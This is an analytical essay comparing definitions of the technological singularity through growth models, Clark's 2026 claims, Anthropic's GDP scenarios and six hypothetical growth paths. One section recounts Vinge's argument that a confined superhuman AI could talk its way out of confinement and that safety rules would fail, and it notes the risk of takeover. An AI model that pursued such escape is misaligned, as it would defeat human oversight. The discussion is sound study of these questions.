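Vinge wrote in his essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was forecasting when forecasts would stop being possible. This is consistent, because someone can estimate when an event will happen without being able to predict what follows it.

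A growth model also predicts very little. It may predict 30% growth in total output, but not which industries will grow, who will own them or whether people will like the result. If output does grow at that rate, this shows only that the total was predictable. Someone who can't foresee anything about their own job or country may reasonably feel that the future is still unpredictable.

Moreover, modelers don't always believe the numbers their models produce. On its default settings, GATE gives world growth of 30% a year by 2035. But Cunningham quotes Erdil, its lead author, as saying that he doesn't predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. Erdil expects it to take longer and allows for the model being wrong. If world growth did reach 30% in 2035, GATE would have been right, Erdil too cautious, and nearly all the expert forecasts wrong. Most economists would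 be far more surprised than Erdil, since their range for American growth in 2050 stops at 7% even with rapid AI progress. A judge should treat that as a mistake about which model to trust rather than as the end of predictability.

### Fast growth from minds no better than ours

Growth and intelligence are separate, because an economy could grow very fast without any superhuman minds. Hanson's example is an economy of emulated brains, also called uploads, which are computer programs that copy particular human brains closely enough to do the same jobs. If the computer for one emulated engineer costs $20,000 and the engineer earns $40,000 a year after running costs, six months of earnings would buy a computer for a second copy. If the owners reinvested everything, the number of engineers could double at least every six months without any of them being cleverer than the original.

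Pay would fall as the copies multiplied, and the doubling would slow unless the supply of energy, buildings and materials kept up. But growth in an economy like this would not be limited by the time it takes to produce and raise a human being, which Hanson emphasised in his reply to Vinge.

Good would not count any of the copies as an ultraintelligent machine, because none far surpasses the cleverest people. He might well expect one soon, given how many of the copies could work on designing machines. But that isn't certain, because human-level minds have long studied intelligence without making themselves much smarter, and copies of them would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

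In his 1998 reply, Vinge wrote that speeding up uploads gives only weak superhumanity, since the participants "would not become much greater within themselves", but that a form of superhumanity would exist as far as the outside world was concerned. By this standard, copies that run at ordinary human speed would not be even weakly superhuman, however fast the economy grew.

Looking only for a superhuman machine could also miss a singularity in Vinge's sense. Vinge thought that people and computers, closely linked, might together become superhuman. In 1993 he believed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. The relevant comparison is between what such teams can do and what people could do without computers.

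### Superhuman ability in a slow economy

In the opposite case, machines outperform people in many fields while output grows at an ordinary rate. Mathematics is a good test because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Suppose that AI systems solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, and produce proofs faster than anyone can read them. If research mathematics accounts for 0.01% of all spending, making it free raises output by about 0.01%. Any larger effect has to come from engineers and programmers who find uses for the new theorems, which can take decades. With American output per hour growing at about 2% a year in 2026, nobody can tell from the growth figures whether machines have overtaken mathematicians.

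Results like these would be strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of superintelligence, which has to cover virtually all intellectual work. Mathematics would also remain partly predictable, because a simple program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without seeing why. The results would meet Clark's definition within mathematics, but engineers could still rely on the theorems.

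The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader advance. In its rapid scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and creates important technologies by itself. Robots in automated factories can do every task. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happens, their median forecast for growth in 2050 is 3.5%. The United States last had a decade of growth above that rate in 1992–2001.

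The economists' reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the chance of war or social collapse, and Moll and Imas would add their own. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with standard growth models, in which robots that can build more robots should raise growth by much more than one percentage point within 20 years. The respondents may have expected very long delays, or they may not have fully accepted the scenario they were asked to imagine. Their answers show that many economists think superhuman AI is compatible with modest growth, but they aren't an example of the two occurring together.

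Hanson raised a related difficulty in 1998. He tried reading Vinge as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, but saw problems when he measured progress by growth in world output. His published reply explains one problem, that faster thinking might raise output once without raising the growth rate afterwards.

Good would judge this case by what the machines can do, so GDP growth of 2% would not be evidence against their being ultraintelligent. Superhuman mathematics would interest him mainly if it carried over to designing better machines.

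Vinge's position is harder to determine. His superhuman minds would exist, but he also expected them to speed up progress, and slow growth might mean that nobody was letting them. His 1998 wording requires only that progress become less understandable, and the mathematics could meet that condition in its own field. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". On that reading, a slow economy rules out a singularity only if nothing else changes much either. Vinge's list of scenarios supports this reading, because he put a singularity that nobody could recognise under the same heading as no singularity.

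### Whether people have to lose control

Vinge described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and he didn't think confinement would work. He compared a confined machine to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, this person could surely think of helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

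Even so, his definition doesn't include loss of control. He also imagines a singularity that turns out as well as anyone could hope, in which unaltered humans might even appear to be the masters of "godlike slaves". Good's proviso that the machine be docile also allows for people to stay in charge. Both men leave open whether humans would keep control after superhuman minds arrive.

People can also lose control without any superhuman machine. For example, an unintelligent automated power grid could fail in ways that its operators can't stop. Even when a superintelligence exists, control can pass to people instead of machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger. Most people would then lose control of their future to a few others. GDP might rise or fall in any of these cases, so anyone who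 adds loss of control as a criterion should report it separately from growth and intelligence, and specify who lost control and who or what gained it.

The strongest link between control and growth is probably speed. Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law. At 3% annual growth, the economy grows 6% in that time. At 100%, it quadruples, and the law may regulate industries that have already disappeared. Parliament could lose control of such an economy even if every machine followed its instructions and none was smarter than a person.

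## Six growth paths judged by each definition

Clark's claim that the singularity has begun is a good first case because his lecture contained a growth figure, a claim about science and a warning that Reuters turned into a claim about human control. He gave the 2026 Per Jacobsson Lecture on 17 October, during the IMF and World Bank annual meetings.

### Three claims in one lecture

Jack Clark's central claim was about science. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he said that this year brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", citing AI's recent progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and better infrastructure supports more capable AI. He also expected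 every scientist to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts.

Clark said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI kept improving and spread through the economy.

Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which is based on a Reuters story, describes the singularity as a point where AI development "outpaces human control". The article doesn't quote Clark as saying this, and his newsletter defines the singularity by whether people can *understand* new science. People can lose understanding without losing control, since a mathematician who can't follow a machine's proof can still switch the machine off. Reuters had some basis for mentioning control, because Clark did warn that autonomous systems might do research faster than people can supervise it, but he didn't make control part of his definition.

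Clark gives the example of Physical Superintelligence, a startup that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, so nobody has to take the startup's word that the proof is correct.

But Clark's definition also depends on how fast people can understand such results. In *Import AI 482*, he suggests that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding this year's machine-written mathematics as the machines spent producing it. At a ratio of 100, a team of mathematicians would need 300 days to understand a proof that a machine produced in three, and keeping up with one system that never stopped would take 100 teams. Measuring that ratio and the backlog of results nobody has understood would test his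 claim far better than measuring GDP. The claim seems plausible for parts of mathematics, but a few striking proofs don't establish it for science as a whole.

In the previous issue, Clark calls a massive acceleration of science due to AI one of the "hallmarks" of the singularity. This hallmark is easier to meet than his definition, because science could move three times as fast and its readers could still keep up.

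### What the $44 trillion scenario assumes

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. They make assumptions about how much of people's work AI can affect, how often firms use it for that work, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The table shows their three scenarios at the start of 2030, with growth as an ordinary yearly percentage and output in 2025 prices.

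| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
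| US output | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 16.6% growth rate (15.4% on the technical report's logarithmic scale) applies only to the last year of the scenario. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, output rises by 40%, or about 10% a year.

In the model, cognitive work makes up 62.4% of all work, and AI does a little under half of that cognitive work. AI can affect about 80% of it by 2030, and firms use AI for 60% of the affected part. Press reports overstate this share. Financial Express, for example, writes that AI takes over most knowledge-based tasks.

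AI accounts for only about $11 trillion of the $44 trillion, since the model puts output in 2030 at about $33.5 trillion without AI. The result also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital such as computers and data centres. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital, which they say is a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Output in the extreme scenario would be about $40.7 trillion if the capital stock rose by only 1%, and about $48 trillion if firms could get unlimited capital at the old price.

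The scenario also gives little support to Clark's claim about science. He reasoned that so much growth would require new industries and inventions, but nearly all of the extra growth in the model comes from automating existing work and adding capital. Faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model assumes the gains from such AI, so it can't be evidence that Clark's feedback loop will happen.

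Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the technology whose spread produces the growth. Clark helped start the scenario project and directed it throughout, and the estimate of how much work AI affects today comes from usage data for Anthropic's own product, Claude. But the assumptions are public, and anyone can change them in an online tool. The extreme scenario would also make poor advertising, since nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in it and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Anthropic reports that some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, and that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

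Economic data won't settle the question soon, because the three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### The four tests

Judging several paths fairly requires the same tests for all of them.

1. Infinity: output has to become infinite at a finite date on the path as a whole.
2. Jump: world output has to double at least eight times as fast as before and keep that up for at least three doublings. The switch has to take less time than output used to take to double.
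3. Unpredictability: people can no longer forecast the things they plan for far enough ahead to respond.
4. Intelligence: machines have to greatly exceed people in virtually all intellectual work, and they have to be the cause of what happens.

The second test uses a ratio so that it can also apply to the Industrial Revolution, when growth was slow by modern standards. World output now grows by 3.1% a year and doubles in 22.7 years. To pass, it would have to double every 2.8 years, or grow by about 28% a year.

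### The six paths

The first path is Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI automates about half of cognitive work between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. US output would go from doubling every 35 years to doubling every 4.5 years, which is 7.8 times as fast. If the rest of the world, which produces about three-quarters of output, kept growing at 3.1%, world output would double only twice as fast as now. Even if every country matched the American rate, it would double only five times as fast. The path also fails the intelligence test, because AI still cannot do about a fifth of cognitive work in 2030.

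On the second path, AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all intellectual work, but world output grows by only 4.5% a year for 15 years. Growth stays this low because firms adopt the AI slowly and physical work remains scarce, much as Moll and Imas expect. Output rises by 94% over the 15 years. At that rate it doubles every 15.7 years, which is only 1.4 times as fast as now.

In the third path, growth climbs from today's rate for five years, then holds at 30% a year for twenty. The growth comes from robots and AI workers that are no cleverer than a competent person but can build more of themselves. To sustain that growth if people invest 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, each dollar of machines has to produce $1.75 a year. That is about six times what a dollar of capital produces in Korinek and colleagues' starting economy. Over those twenty years, output grows to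 190 times its initial level. For comparison, the economist Ben Jones estimates in Vox's *How AI could explode the economy* that a typical American is about 100 times richer than people were when economic growth began.

The fourth path is based on a suggestion by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher cited by Moll and Imas, that people should allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. In the strongest version, world output doubles every year for ten years and grows 1,024-fold. The economy would grow 16-fold during a government's four-year term. With the same saving and wear as on the third path, a dollar of machines would have to produce $5.25 a year, about 18 times today's figure, although improving technology could supply part of the growth. AI does all production and research on this path, but it could do so because there are very many AIs, without any being smarter than people.

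On the fifth path, AI speeds up research, which raises output, which funds more AI. The growth rate starts at 4% a year and doubles each time output doubles, so without limits output would become infinite after 25 years. At some point scarce resources bring growth back down to 3%, and the path passes the jump test only if this happens late enough. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 25, so the first one that is fast enough begins with 5.7 years left. The test requires two more, after which output is about 35 times its starting level and about eight and a half months remain. If the limit took effect when output was ten times its starting level, only one fast doubling would have been completed.

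The Industrial Revolution serves as a control. Mechanised production, and the science and investment that supported it, caused the change, and its effects have lasted more than two centuries. On Hanson's rounder figures, world output began doubling 60 times as fast, and the transition was quick enough to meet his rule. The Industrial Revolution passes the jump test even if his 58-year curve counts as a separate regime, because the first step would still be 15-fold.

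| Path | Infinity | Jump | Unpredictability | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's extreme scenario, to 2030 | Not met | Not met | Undetermined: whether forecasts of jobs and tax revenue held up | Not met |
| Superhuman AI with 4.5% growth for 15 years | Not met | Not met | Undetermined: whether people could foresee what the machines would do | Met, by assumption |
| 30% a year for 20 years | Not met | Met | Undetermined: whether people could forecast jobs, prices and laws | Not met, by assumption |
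| Yearly doublings for 10 years | Not met | Met | Undetermined: whether forecasts for the next two or three years were still useful | Undetermined: whether AI was cleverer than people or just more numerous |
| Growth rises with output until a limit | Not met | Undetermined: how large output was when the limit took effect | Undetermined: whether anyone foresaw the limit | Undetermined: whether machines overtook people before the limit took effect |
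| Industrial Revolution | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |

The unpredictability column has many gaps because we can tell little from a growth path about what people were able to forecast. Total output might be easy to predict on the third and fourth paths, since it grows at a constant rate. The fifth path could surprise people badly, because someone who extrapolated growth a year ahead just before output reached a tenfold limit would overestimate the next year's output by about 62%.

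The extreme scenario's 16.6% growth would surprise most people. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI and ran the answers through their model. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 10% annual growth in 2030. Anthropic says about 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

The Industrial Revolution gets a "not met" for unpredictability because output took at least about 15 years to double, which left people time to respond. Shalizi would disagree, since he holds that the Industrial Revolution made long-range prediction impossible.

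### The verdicts most open to dispute

Many people will object that Anthropic's extreme scenario should count as a jump, since it would raise American growth from about 2% a year to more than 16%. The objection is strong if we judge the United States alone, because a speed-up of 7.8 times is so close to eight that whether it counts depends on the exact threshold chosen.

Duration is a bigger problem. Output in the scenario is 40% higher than in mid-2026, so it hasn't yet doubled, and three doublings at the scenario's growth rate would take 13.5 years. Nothing in the model suggests that the rate would last that long. Much of the growth comes from AI taking over cognitive work, and AI already does about half of that work by 2030. Robots could take over physical work next, but the model excludes rapid progress in robotics.

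The verdict would change if growth spread to the rest of the world and kept rising. If world output grew 28% a year from the start of 2030, it would double for the third time in the middle of 2038. Until then, a judge could say only that a jump seemed to be under way.

The second path passes only the intelligence test, so it is a singularity only for someone who defines the word by superhuman minds. An economist may raise the opposite objection here, that it is absurd to call a period a singularity when output less than doubles in 15 years. But the growth rate can't settle this. In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.5%, slightly faster than on the second path, although AI can affect only about half of cognitive work and does less than a fifth of it. Widely used AI of moderate ability and barely used superintelligence could therefore produce almost the same GDP figures.

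Evidence that people were still better at a substantial part of intellectual work would reverse this verdict. Clark himself reports one such result from 2026, on FrontierML, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems turn money into better performance on 21 machine-learning tasks. With $200 to spend on each task, the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, gained 58.8 points, while a human researcher gained 66.1. Clark also reports that the best model on another benchmark, Realtime-Bench, passed only 36% of tasks when it had to act in real time. (Models with high reasoning settings got closer to 70% or 80% when the clock stopped while they thought.) If machines in the 2030s still lost to people on a range of benchmarks like these, they wouldn't be superintelligent, and the second path would fail all the tests it could be judged on. The verdict would also change if the machines were superhuman but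 something else, such as a fast-growing workforce, explained the extra growth.

The fifth path fails the infinity test because the blow-up condition requires the feedback to continue at every higher level of output, and a limit stops it. Someone judging the path in year 20 would still have good reason to call the growth singular, since it would have reached 20% a year and the projected date of infinite output would have stayed the same for two decades.

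Reversing that verdict would require a reason to believe that the feedback had no limit, such as loops that kept getting shorter with no minimum length, and more years of good data from before the limit wouldn't provide one. A critic could instead use a weaker definition that counts growth as singular for as long as a singular curve describes it better than any equally simple alternative. The fifth path would then qualify for more than twenty years. But the world economy might also have qualified for centuries before about 1955, if the studies that fit a hyperbola to that period are right, and hardly anybody living then would have noticed a singularity.
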